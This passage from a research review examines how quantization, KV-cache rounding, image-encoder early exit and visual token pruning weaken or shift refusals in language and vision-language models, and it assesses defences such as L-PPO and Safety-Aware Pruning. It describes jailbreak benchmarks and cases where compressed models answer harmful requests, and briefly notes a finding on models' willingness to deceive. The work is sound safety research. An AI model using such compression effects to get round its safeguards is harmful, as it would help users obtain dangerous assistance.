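Other 4-bit results are also small or mixed. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 16.0 per cent to 17.5 with AWQ and 19.2 with GPTQ, while Gemma-7B's fell slightly with both. The standard deviation for Llama was about 3 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantization affected a model's willingness to deceive more than its refusals, so a refusal test alone could miss other safety problems.

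A compressed model may also move closer to complying with harmful requests without actually complying. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) examined which words a model is internally ready to use just before it answers. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B refused slightly more harmful requests (78.9 per cent, up from 75.4), but words associated with compliance became more prominent on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The same happened in two smaller Qwen3 models. The researchers interpret this as a reduced safety margin, which is plausible, but they note that such words also occur in polite refusals, so the signal is ambiguous.

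4-bit quantization generally seems less dangerous than removing half of the weights, at least for backbones of about seven billion weights or more. The closest thing to a general comparison is *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score fell from 55.2 to 53.2 per cent after pruning with Wanda, but was 55.3 per cent with 4-bit GPTQ. This evidence is indirect because the comparison included no refusal test.

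### Rounding the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues tested how quantizing the key-value cache affects refusal in 11 text-only models. The table shows the conditional flip rate for six of them on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. This rate is the percentage of requests refused before quantization that the model complied with afterwards.

| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
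| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |

No setting below 8 bits was safe for every model, and refusals often dropped abruptly. Gemma-2-9B kept almost all of its refusals at 3 bits but lost almost all of them at 2 bits.

An average refusal rate can hide changes in which requests a model refuses. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent, but the model answered 50 of the 328 requests it had previously refused and refused 44 it had previously answered. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 3 per cent, so the usual check on compression would not have revealed the change either.

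Llama-3.1-8B is a more extreme example. On HarmBench, a harder set of 320 harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 65.3 to 76.6 per cent with a 3-bit cache, which looks like an improvement. The conditional flip rate was nevertheless 12.0 per cent. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Refused at 3 bits | Answered at 3 bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at 16 bits | 184 | 25 | 209 |
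| Answered at 16 bits | 61 | 50 | 111 |
| Total | 245 | 75 | 320 |

The compressed model answered 25 requests that the original had refused, but it also refused 61 that the original had answered, so total refusals rose. It had also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On a separate set of safe questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of false refusals rose from 7.6 to 30.4 per cent.

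Qwen-2.5-7B's 90 per cent flip rate at 4 bits is harder to interpret. Its perplexity had risen from 6.5 to about 45,000, so the model had almost stopped working as a language model. The automatic classifier also recorded refusals for 97 per cent of the safe questions. Human annotators checked a sample of the harmful requests and found nearly the same flip rate as the classifier, so the loss of refusals seems real, but it was part of a general collapse.

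Much of that collapse started in Qwen's earliest layers. Rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits flipped 69 per cent of its refusals on a smaller test. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 reduced the flip rate on AdvBench from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent. In other models the damage was spread over many layers, and using a separate scale for every 64 channels worked better.

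The keys were more sensitive to rounding than the values. In eight of the nine main models, rounding only the keys caused at least three quarters of the loss of refusals. Kundu and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary accuracy in LLaVA, where giving more bits to the keys than to the values worked much better than the reverse. This suggests that a vision-language model's cache has some of the same weak points, but doesn't show that refusal would fail in the same way.

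A developer can also save memory by deleting tokens from the cache, but the measured effect on refusals depends heavily on how they are counted. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B harmful requests after a long stretch of irrelevant text, then deleted about 70 per cent of the cache. Refusals counted by stock phrases fell from 98.0 to 80.5 per cent, while those counted by a trained classifier went from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent. The model was still refusing, but in different words, and a human annotator sided with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed.

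*AnchorKV* (2026) reports weaker safety when a method deletes a large share of the tokens. But after any kind of compression, some of the safety losses that researchers have measured with keywords may only be changes in wording.

### Do the text results apply to images?

The text results probably apply best to typed harmful requests, because the wording of a request affects refusal more than the image does. The pruning experiments support this, since Wanda weakened refusal with and without images.

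Even without compression, an image can change how close the backbone is to refusing. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a blank image changed how often five models refused harmless requests. In three of them, the internal refusal signal had moved in the same direction as the refusal rate by the last input token, before the answer began.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a backbone refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and that rounding lowers the score by 0.5. The model still refuses a plain-text request that scored 1.0 before rounding. But if adding an image to the request lowers its original score to 0.3, rounding takes it to −0.2 and the model complies, a failure that a text-only test would miss.

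Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6 per cent of harmful requests without an image and between 88 and 99 per cent with one, even when the image was blank. For a model like this, a text-only test might overstate the danger of compression. The direction of the effect varies between models, so no simple correction would convert a text-only result into a result with images.

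The evidence has a larger gap for harm that appears only in the picture. Text-only studies can't cover it, and the trustworthiness tests in *LVLM-Compress-Bench* didn't measure refusal. Harmful pictures trigger the backbone's refusal mechanism less reliably than harmful words do, so refusals of harmful pictures may already be closer to failing and may disappear first under compression. To test this reasonable guess, researchers would need to quantize only the backbone and present the same harmful content as typed text, as writing in an image and as a picture.

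Cache quantization adds a risk that text-only experiments can't measure. If a whole layer shares one scale, a few extreme values among the visual tokens could reduce the precision with which the words of a harmful request are stored. Xu and colleagues found that adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler text didn't consistently worsen the problem, but visual tokens may have a different range of values. Giving each token its own scale would keep the image from affecting how the text is rounded, though rounding the visual tokens could still weaken a refusal that depends on the image.

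## What happens to refusal when the image encoder is compressed?

Skipping the last layers of the image encoder, a method called early exit, can make a model answer harmful typed requests it would otherwise refuse, even though the backbone is unchanged. Early exit is much cruder than 4-bit quantization, however. A limited search found no study that quantizes or prunes only the encoder and then measures refusal, so the effect of those methods can only be inferred from experiments that measured other things.

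### Taking the image from an earlier layer

Bachu and colleagues tested early exit in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They gave each model a harmful typed request with a harmless image, and passed the projector the output of an earlier encoder layer than usual. For LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder has 24 layers, the two versions are

normal: answer = backbone(projector(e₂₃), request)

early exit: answer = backbone(projector(eₗ), request)

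where eₗ is the set of image vectors after layer l. Only the visual tokens differ.

One of their test sets uses ten harmful requests about weapons, drugs and sexual harassment. The researchers added a phrase such as "in this city?" to each request and paired it at random with a harmless picture, such as one of a skyline, a television or a zoo. When a user shows LLaVA-NeXT a picture of cars and asks how to make a gun from household items, the normal model replies that it can't help because this is illegal and dangerous. With an exit at layer 10 or 11, the model starts to give instructions.

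### The judges disagree about the earliest exits

The table shows four measures of harm for LLaVA-1.5 on these requests, averaged over groups of exit layers. The Llama Guard and human ratings are attack success rates in per cent. Lower toxicity scores and higher reward scores are better.

| Exit layer | Llama Guard | Human raters | Toxicity score | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 | 29.5 | 8.2 | 0.57 |
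| 9–16 | 70.0 | 55.1 | 12.9 | −0.34 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 66.0 | 11.0 | −0.52 |

Llama Guard flagged the most harmful answers after the earliest exits, but the human raters reversed that order and found the fewest after early exits. The three volunteers didn't know which layer had produced an answer, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a second set, which pairs harmful requests with ordinary photographs, they again found the fewest harmful answers after early exits, at 39.7 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for the middle layers and 64.4 per cent for the late ones.

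The human order is more believable, because a model that takes its image from the first few layers does poorly even on ordinary questions about pictures. Accuracy was 24.8 per cent for exits from layers 1 to 8, compared with 74.1 per cent for layers 17 to 24. Bachu and colleagues acknowledge that early exits sometimes lead to incomplete or incoherent answers, and that Llama Guard, which once labelled a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe, makes mistakes.

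Some of the answers that the researchers present as harmful also have almost no content. When asked to design a website for making drug pipes, Llama 3.2 Vision with an exit at layer 1 listed "identify the purpose of the website" as its first step. With an exit at layer 5, it described a picture of a television as a person holding a crack pipe, which is a failure of perception and gives the user no help.

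The toxicity and reward scores also support the order from the human ratings, at least for the earliest exits. The support is weak because the toxicity score penalises harmful words even in a refusal, and the reward model was trained on well-formed answers, so its scores for broken ones may mean little. A sentence declining to write a manual on sexual harassment had a toxicity score of 42, while "I'm sorry" alone scored 1.7. The human percentages are also limited, as each rests on a few dozen answers at most. Each volunteer rated only 200 answers across all the layer groups, before and after safety training.

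The late exits are therefore the worrying ones. With them, the model still answers most ordinary questions correctly, but people judged about two thirds of its answers to harmful requests to be harmful.

### How much of this is due to the early exit?

Those percentages need a comparison with the normal model, which the tables in the paper don't provide. The rate at the default layer appears only as a point on a graph, and the late group includes that layer.

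Llama Guard's average over eight late layers is 48.5 per cent, so their rates add up to 388. If the default layer's rate were zero, the other seven would average 388 ÷ 7, or about 55 per cent. If it were 40 per cent, the others would average about 50 per cent, and the early exit would have added only about 10 points.

A default rate of 40 per cent is plausible for LLaVA-1.5, whose unsafe rate in the VLSafe tests was 61.5 per cent, although those tests used different requests and a different judge. Bachu and colleagues report that harmful answers are significantly more likely at intermediate layers than at the default one. In their printed examples, the normal versions of all three models refuse requests that the early-exit versions answer. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but the 75 per cent in the first row of the table makes its size look much more certain than it is.

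### Why unfamiliar visual tokens might weaken refusal

Bachu and colleagues argue that refusals are lost because an earlier encoder layer's output, combined with the words of a harmful request, puts the backbone in a state that its safety training never covered. This explanation resembles the representation-shift account of blank images, but here the encoder moves the visual tokens further from those used in training.

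The mismatch alone doesn't explain why the ability to answer survives a late exit better than the ability to refuse. One possible reason is that LLaVA-1.5 was trained to answer questions about many images but learned to refuse mostly from text. Its ability to answer may therefore tolerate a wider range of visual tokens than its ability to refuse.

If the explanation is right, the danger comes from changing layers after training, not from using a shallower layer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower*, argue that developers take features from the encoder's final layers largely by convention. A model trained from the start on the output of layer 18 would have no mismatch there. Bachu and colleagues raise the same concern about designs that combine features from several layers, since safety training on visual tokens from one source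 may not carry over to another.

### Training the backbone to refuse after an early exit

The remedy that Bachu and colleagues propose, L-PPO, gives the backbone safety training on the output of the chosen exit layer. It adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. The model receives a harmful request and a harmless image, with the visual tokens taken from layer l, and writes an answer. A reward model scores the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward is

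R = score of the answer − η · (distance from the original model)

The second term, weighted by η, discourages the backbone from drifting so far that it loses its ordinary abilities.

PPO also limits each update. Let K be the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, and let A be how much better the answer scored than expected. The training maximises

min(K · A, clip(K, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

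where "clip" keeps K between the two limits. Suppose a refusal has A = 2 and ε is 0.2. Raising K to 1.2 increases the objective to 2.4, but raising it to 1.5 brings no further gain, so a single lucky answer can't change the model too much.

The researchers trained only small matrices added to the backbone, using requests from RedTeam-2K, a collection separate from the test set. The next table compares L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. It shows attack success rates, in per cent, on the ten-request test set.

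| Exit layer | Llama Guard, before | Llama Guard, fine-tuning | Llama Guard, L-PPO | Humans, before | Humans, L-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 | 51.2 | 45.2 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| 9–16 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 20.0 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 45.2 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 12.7 |

L-PPO reduces harmful answers at every depth by both counts. By the human count, it works best on the late exits, where the problem is worst. Fine-tuning barely helps outside the earliest layers, and the researchers suspect that it overfits to the wording of the examples.

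L-PPO doesn't seem to work by making the model refuse everything. On 150 safe questions that sound dangerous, paired with ordinary photographs, the refusal rate rose from 2.9 to 3.2 per cent for late exits and fell from 8.4 to 6.5 per cent for early exits. L-PPO improves the model's responses to harmful requests, but they aren't always proper refusals. In one case, the retrained model replaced a plan for a gun website with the remark that making a gun in the city is possible. In another, it still gave instructions for making a drug pipe.

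L-PPO's success fits the mismatch explanation but doesn't prove it, because more safety training could reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. A better check would be to train on the default layer's output and then test the earlier exits. If the explanation is right, that training should help much less than L-PPO does.

L-PPO also works on one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues leave joint training for all layers to future work, and warn that it could weaken safety at individual layers or reduce the model's usefulness. This limitation hardly matters for a developer who ships a model with a single fixed exit.

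### Is quantizing the encoder similar?

Early exit changes the visual tokens far more than ordinary quantization is meant to. Exiting at layer 18 skips five layers that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. Quantization keeps every layer, and good methods are designed to keep the final output close to the original.

Early exit also saves less memory than quantization. In LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, deleting five of the 24 encoder layers would save about 0.9 per cent of the model's memory, while storing the whole encoder at 4 bits would save 3.2 per cent. A developer who wants to save memory has little reason to choose early exit, and its effect on refusal is a poor estimate of quantization's effect.

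In part of their work, Elluru and colleagues compressed only the image encoder or only the projector of Qwen3-VL-2B, then traced which components and features the model used. The patterns were much the same as in their main analysis. This is mildly reassuring about how the model processes images, but this analysis doesn't measure how many refusals were lost.

*Q-MLLM* (2025) defends against attacks through images by using vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. Its 7-billion-weight model resisted every harmful request from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench when the requests came as text alone, but not all of them when they came with harmful images. Evidently the backbone could refuse, and the remaining failures depended on the images. Vector quantization is different from storing an encoder's weights with fewer bits, so the experiment doesn't show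 how that kind of compression affects refusal.

### Quantized CLIP models can become more reliable

The largest relevant study of encoders suggests that quantization does more than add random damage. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantized ten CLIP-type models with 16 methods and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. These models don't generate text, so they can't refuse requests, but LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder of this type.

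The researchers tested weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits, with activations at 8 bits. Calibration improved in nearly 40 per cent of the 8-bit tests, meaning the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Resistance to noise, blur and similar corruption improved by 8.9 per cent on average among versions that lost no more than 2 per cent of their accuracy. Some models also became better at telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones.

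In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (ICML 2026), accuracy and calibration improved together in only 8.5 per cent of the 8-bit tests. Quantizing a finished model without retraining reduced its accuracy by more than 5 per cent in 44 per cent of cases. The paper's conference summary is therefore generous in saying that compressed models "frequently outperform their originals".

Plain rounding crossed that 5 per cent threshold in 62 per cent of cases. Rotating the vectors first, which spreads outliers over many dimensions, reduced that share to 5.6 per cent, and combining rotation with learned rounding steps reduced it to zero.

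Bouguerra and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by the way rounding affects strong and weak signals. They split the encoder's output into independent directions, ordered by how much the output varies along each, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for every direction k:

SQNRₖ = 10 · log₁₀(signal power along k ÷ rounding-error power along k)

If the rounding error is about 0.03 in every direction, a strong direction where the signal is typically 3 has 10,000 times as much signal power as error power, or 40 decibels. In a weak direction where the signal is also 0.03, the ratio is 0 decibels and the information is mostly lost. Strong directions tend to carry an object's overall shape and type, while weak ones tend to carry fine detail. Losing that detail helps when it is noise but hurts when the task depends on it.

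This suggests two ways in which a quantized encoder could affect refusal when the harm is in the picture. Small or faint writing may depend on the weak directions, so a typographic attack could become harder to read. The encoder may also rely more on the background. To test this, Bouguerra and colleagues used photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings and measured the relative gap

(accuracy in usual surroundings − accuracy in unusual ones) ÷ accuracy in usual surroundings

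With plain rounding, the gap grew by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points at 4 bits. With rotation and learned steps, it was essentially unchanged at 8 bits and grew by 4.0 points at 4 bits. By analogy, a heavily quantized encoder might be more likely to miss a weapon on a kitchen table than a weapon at a shooting range. This is only a plausible extrapolation, because the study did not include harmful pictures.

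The gain in resistance to noise doesn't imply resistance to attack images. These tests used random or natural corruption and did not include deliberate attacks.

Another result matters more for refusals of typed requests. When the researchers quantized models without retraining, those whose image vectors stayed closest to the originals tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.32). With retraining, this correlation disappeared overall and reversed among the versions that beat the original model. The encoders that improved most had moved away from their original output. This doesn't hurt image classification, but a language backbone was trained to use the original output. If the mismatch explanation for early exit is right, an encoder retrained this way could classify images better and still weaken refusal. *Robust CLIP* avoided much of this risk by retraining its encoders to match the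 original encoder's output.

Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantizing the text side of CLIP without retraining raised calibration error by 98 per cent, and that the vision side was generally more robust. This doesn't directly show whether the vision pathway or the language backbone is more sensitive, because CLIP's text side is a small network that turns captions into vectors for comparison with images, not a language backbone. The extra error also arises partly because CLIP multiplies the outputs of two separately rounded networks, which LLaVA doesn't do.

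### Removing the encoder's ability to read

*Dyslexify* switches off text-reading heads, which make up at most 10.1 per cent of the attention heads in the CLIP-type encoders tested, with little effect on ordinary image recognition.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers on the encoder's summary vector at each layer to see where information about objects and written words appears. Information about objects built up gradually, while information about words was scarce in the first half of the encoder and then rose sharply. At the last layer, the classifiers identified the written word more than 99 per cent of the time.

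To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell on that text. Going from the highest share to the lowest, they switched off each head if doing so made the encoder less likely to mistake an object for the word written over it, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1 percentage point.

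A pruning method tested only on ordinary image recognition could remove the same heads by accident. The pruned model might then look safer on typographic attacks only because it could no longer read the text in them.

*Dyslexify* itself would probably do little to LLaVA-1.5, which uses the patch vectors instead of the summary vector. The method doesn't change the heads' effect on the patches, so the patches could change only indirectly, by exchanging information with the altered summary vector in later layers.

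The same distinction limits what these results imply about early exit. Exiting from the first half of the encoder may not defeat typographic attacks. The summary vector contains little information about words at that depth, but the heads copy that information from the patches, so the patches may already contain it. Bachu and colleagues' test sets put the harmful request in typed text, so their results don't show whether a model with an early exit can still read a harmful request in an image, or whether it would refuse one.

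## What happens when visual information is discarded before it reaches the backbone?

Discarding visual tokens can make a model comply with more harmful requests, even though the weights of the encoder and backbone don't change. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this happens when the software keeps the tokens that look most important. Discarding the same number at random doesn't make the model less safe. Results from newer models are mixed, and one form of token pruning made them refuse more often.

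### Eight ways to shrink an image

Wang and colleagues tested eight methods against three collections of attacks: MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV, which combines images with jailbreak techniques developed for text. The table shows the average attack success rate across the three collections and the average score on four tests of ordinary ability, both as percentages.

| Method | Basis for the choice | Tokens removed | Attack success | Ability |
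|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random | chance | 75 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| HiPrune | image | 75 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | image | 75 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | image | 75 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| TRIM | question | 75 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| SparseVLM | question | 75 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| FitPrune | question | 75 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | learned queries | 99.3 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | learned queries | 99.8 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

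The six methods that select tokens by importance raised attack success by about 6 to 9 points. FasterVLM raised it by 9 points while lowering ability by only 0.2 points. Question-guided methods, which the paper describes as the most harmful, raised attack success on average by only about one point more than image-guided methods.

For the five methods with separate results, attack success rose by an average of 10 points on MM-SafetyBench and 9 on FigStep, where most of the harmful content is in the image, but by only 5 on JailBreakV. The increase on FigStep is surprising because token pruning usually makes text in images harder to read, which should cause those attacks to fail.

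Some successful attacks gave the attacker little of value. In one example, the image shows a military vehicle and the user asks for the steps of the activity. With TRIM, the model suggests research, design, prototyping and testing. This answer counts as a jailbreak, although the steps would fit almost any product.

### Does the background protect the model?

Wang and colleagues propose that harmless background tokens normally dilute the influence of harmful ones. Methods that select by importance tend to discard the background and keep the main objects, which in an attack are often the harmful part. Attention weights must add up to one, so the attention that went to the background moves to the tokens that remain. The harmful share of the attention on the image is

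harmful share = S ÷ (S + N)

where S is the total attention weight on harmful tokens, before normalisation, and N is the same total for harmless background.

Suppose S is 3 and N is 7, so the harmful share is 0.30. Removing 80 per cent of the background lowers N to 1.4 and raises the share to 3 ÷ 4.4, or 0.68. Removing a random 80 per cent of all tokens lowers S to 0.6 and N to 1.4 on average, so the share stays at 0.30. This would explain why random pruning didn't make LLaVA-1.5 less safe.

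The formula leaves out the attention that goes to the words of the request. If those words have a weight of 10 in the same example, the results change:

| | S | N | Harmful share of image attention | Harmful share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 80% of background removed | 3 | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 80% of all tokens removed at random | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

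Selective pruning still increases the harmful share, but by much less, and random pruning now reduces it to a third. Under random pruning, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 59.4 per cent with all tokens kept to 55.6 per cent with 80 per cent removed and 34.9 per cent with 99 per cent removed. Less attention to harmful tokens could explain this fall, but so could the loss of information about the image.

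To test the explanation more directly, the researchers changed how sharply the model concentrates its attention. In LLaVA-1.5 with TRIM, they divided the attention scores of the image tokens by a temperature τ before converting them into weights. A higher τ spreads the weights more evenly. They measured the spread by its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ

where αᵢ is token i's share of the attention on the image. As τ fell from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58 to 65 per cent. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the model received the same tokens throughout.

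The test has two weaknesses. ScienceQA accuracy varied more across the temperatures (from 60 to 69 per cent) than attack success did, so some settings may have affected the model's ability to follow requests as well as its safety. Changing the scores of the image tokens can also change the total attention the image receives.

The other evidence is weaker. All six selective methods have lower entropy and higher attack success than the original model, but FasterVLM, which has the highest attack success of the six, has the second-highest entropy. When the researchers removed the foreground directly from the images, attack success fell from 59.4 to 50.0 per cent, and when they removed the background, it rose to 65.87 per cent. However, the attack success and ScienceQA scores for background removal match those for TRIM to two decimal places, so background removal may not be a separate experiment.

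### Putting some of the background back

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design a repair called Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), which needs no retraining. It first looks for tokens that are both influential and far from a safe direction:

score(v) = average attention from the request to v × (1 − cos(v, v_safe))

Here v_safe is the model's internal state for an instruction such as "Please answer this question safely and accurately." The ten tokens with the highest scores become the "malicious anchors".

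SAP then replaces the least important tenth of the retained tokens with randomly selected discarded ones. When LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 tokens, SAP swaps about 14. Next, it takes 60 per cent of the attention on the anchors and divides it equally among the restored tokens. If the anchors had 0.5 of the attention on the image, they would keep 0.2 and the restored tokens would share an extra 0.3.

The table gives the averages over the same attacks and ability tests as before.

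| Pruning method | Attack success | Attack success with SAP | Ability | Ability with SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| HiPrune | 59.8 | 48.6 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9 | 44.8 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1 | 48.6 | 64.3 | 62.9 |

SAP also keeps nearly all of TRIM's speedup. In the timing test, the original model took 94 milliseconds, TRIM took 56 and TRIM with SAP took 57.

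With SAP, every pruned model had a lower attack success rate than the unpruned model's 54.0 per cent, so SAP must do more than reverse the damage from pruning. Most of the benefit comes from moving attention. With TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, restoring tokens alone lowered attack success from 65.9 to 63.9 per cent, moving attention alone lowered it to 53.6, and doing both lowered it to 52.8. The restored tokens mainly helped preserve ability. Moving attention without them lowered the MMBench score from 66.9 to 63.2, while the full method scored 67.3.

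The paper's abstract reports a reduction in attack success of up to 62 per cent. This is a drop of 62 percentage points, from 72.0 to 10.3 per cent, for FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench. It requires an extended version of SAP that also alters attention to the words of the request. With the standard version, which changes only the image tokens, the rate was 54.6 per cent. The paper reports no ability scores for the extended version, so it may make the model safer but less useful.

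SAP doesn't check that the tokens it restores are harmless, and background tokens may not always be. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with several of the same researchers, measured how far each token in three models was from a safety instruction and marked 0.6 to 1.7 per cent of tokens as harmful. In a violent scene, these included tokens for armed figures and smoke, and several from inconspicuous parts of the background.

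### Why are the query-based models safer?

LLaVA-Mini passes on much more of the image than "one token" suggests, so its attack success rate of 32.0 per cent may not show that heavy compression can improve safety. Wang and colleagues attribute that rate to learned queries, which combine harmful and harmless tokens instead of discarding the background.

*LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds two modules before the backbone. One produces the single visual token, a weighted average of all 576. The other combines the words of the request with information from all 576 visual tokens through several transformer blocks, so the words already carry information from the image when they enter the backbone with the visual token. This is why the model can keep its ability with only one visual token.

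The attention explanation is also hard to apply to this design, because the backbone receives only one visual token and can't spread its attention over different parts of the image. Any balance between harmful and harmless regions must come from the modules before the backbone.

Training is another possible cause of the lower rate, because Zhang and colleagues trained the backbone together with the new modules. The public model linked from their paper also uses Llama-3.1-8B instead of LLaVA-1.5's Vicuna-7B. If the safety comparison used that version, the difference may come from a backbone that was already better at refusing.

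LLaVA-MQT is a closer match because it uses Vicuna-1.5-7B. Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, trained it with a different number of queries at each step, so a single set of weights works with 2 to 256 visual tokens. A 99.3 per cent reduction corresponds to four tokens, at which the model averaged 50.8 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 59.4 at 256 tokens. Attacks may therefore succeed less often at four tokens because the model understands the images less well. Attacks also succeeded less often against ordinary LLaVA-1.5 when 99 per cent of its tokens were removed at random, without any learned queries.

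LLaVA-MQT would allow a cleaner experiment because its weights can stay fixed while the number of visual tokens changes. Researchers could run the same attacks with 256, 64, 16 and 4 tokens and check at each setting whether the model still understood the requests. If genuine refusals increased as the number of tokens fell, compression would be the likely cause.

Learned queries alone don't seem to provide much protection. InstructBLIP-7B also uses them to reduce an image to 32 tokens, but in *Q-MLLM*'s tests it resisted only 51.9 per cent of attacks, compared with 49.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

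### Do newer models behave the same way?

Apart from those on the two query-based models, Wang and colleagues ran every experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which already complied with more than half of the attacks before pruning. The results may therefore not apply to models with stronger safety training.

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They used GPT-5 mini to count proper refusals and gave a separate score to irrelevant answers, where the model had misunderstood the request. The refusal measure agreed with human annotators on 96 per cent of a sample of 100 answers. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL, in per cent.

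| Method | FigStep images | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 60.8 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| FastV | 3.5 | 72.6 | 43.3 | 39.8 |
| PDrop | 7.5 | 67.6 | 42.4 | 39.1 |
| Average pooling | 16.5 | 61.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| VTW | 9.8 | 45.4 | 40.9 | 32.0 |
| OOD-VTP | 34.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 | 50.1 |

FastV barely changes the average refusal rate because large effects on different benchmarks cancel out. It almost eliminates refusals of FigStep images but increases refusals on HADES by 12 percentage points. LLaVA-OneVision's results are also mixed, with an average refusal rate of 26.1 per cent without compression and between 21.9 and 31.9 per cent with the four existing methods.

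Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. FastV's 3.5 per cent on FigStep might mean that Qwen complied with more requests, or that it could no longer read them.

The results may be mixed because paying more attention to harmful content can help the model understand the request, but can also give it more evidence that it should refuse. LLaVA-1.5 seldom refuses these attacks, so a clearer view might mainly help it comply. In Qwen2.5-VL, FastV, PDrop and average pooling all lowered refusals on FigStep, where the original model seldom refused, and raised them on HADES, where it usually did. LLaVA-OneVision doesn't show the same pattern, so this is only a hypothesis.

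OOD-VTP, the method Gu and colleagues propose, is the only one that clearly raised Qwen's average. It removes visual tokens once they are inside the backbone, choosing those that receive the least attention from the second half of the text. The researchers regard these tokens as poorly aligned with language and therefore likely to disrupt refusals. This is nearly the opposite of the buffer explanation, in which the tokens that receive little attention protect the model.

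The timing of pruning may explain part of the conflict. FastV normally discards tokens near the start of the backbone. When its selection rule was applied at layers 13 to 17 instead, Qwen refused 29.5 per cent of FigStep requests by a keyword count, compared with none under ordinary FastV and 19 per cent without pruning. By the middle layers, the text tokens probably already carry much of the image's information, so removing visual tokens no longer removes all the evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary questions. LLaVA-1.5 lost its visual understanding when they removed all the visual tokens from the early layers, but kept most of it when they removed them from later layers.

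Timing isn't the whole explanation, because the best setting for HADES was at layer 2. The researchers also chose the layer and the share of tokens separately for each benchmark, using 30 per cent of its examples. With the layer fixed at 14, the keyword refusal rate on FigStep still rose from 19.0 to 30.5 per cent, but on MM-SafetyBench it rose only from 33.7 to 35.6 per cent.

Pruning also makes optimised perturbations less effective. Gu and colleagues computed attack images for Qwen2.5-VL that succeeded 58 to 66 per cent of the time without pruning. An attacker who knew the full OOD-VTP pruning rule and optimised against it succeeded 12 to 32 per cent of the time. So discarding tokens can help against this kind of attack even when it makes the model less likely to refuse another kind.

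### Replacing visual tokens with entries from a list

The vector quantization in *Q-MLLM* keeps all 576 visual tokens but replaces each with the closest of 16,000 vectors in a learned codebook. Choosing one of 16,000 entries conveys about 14 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers occupies about 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision. The replacement discards much visual detail but doesn't reduce the backbone's computation, because the backbone still processes 576 full-length vectors.

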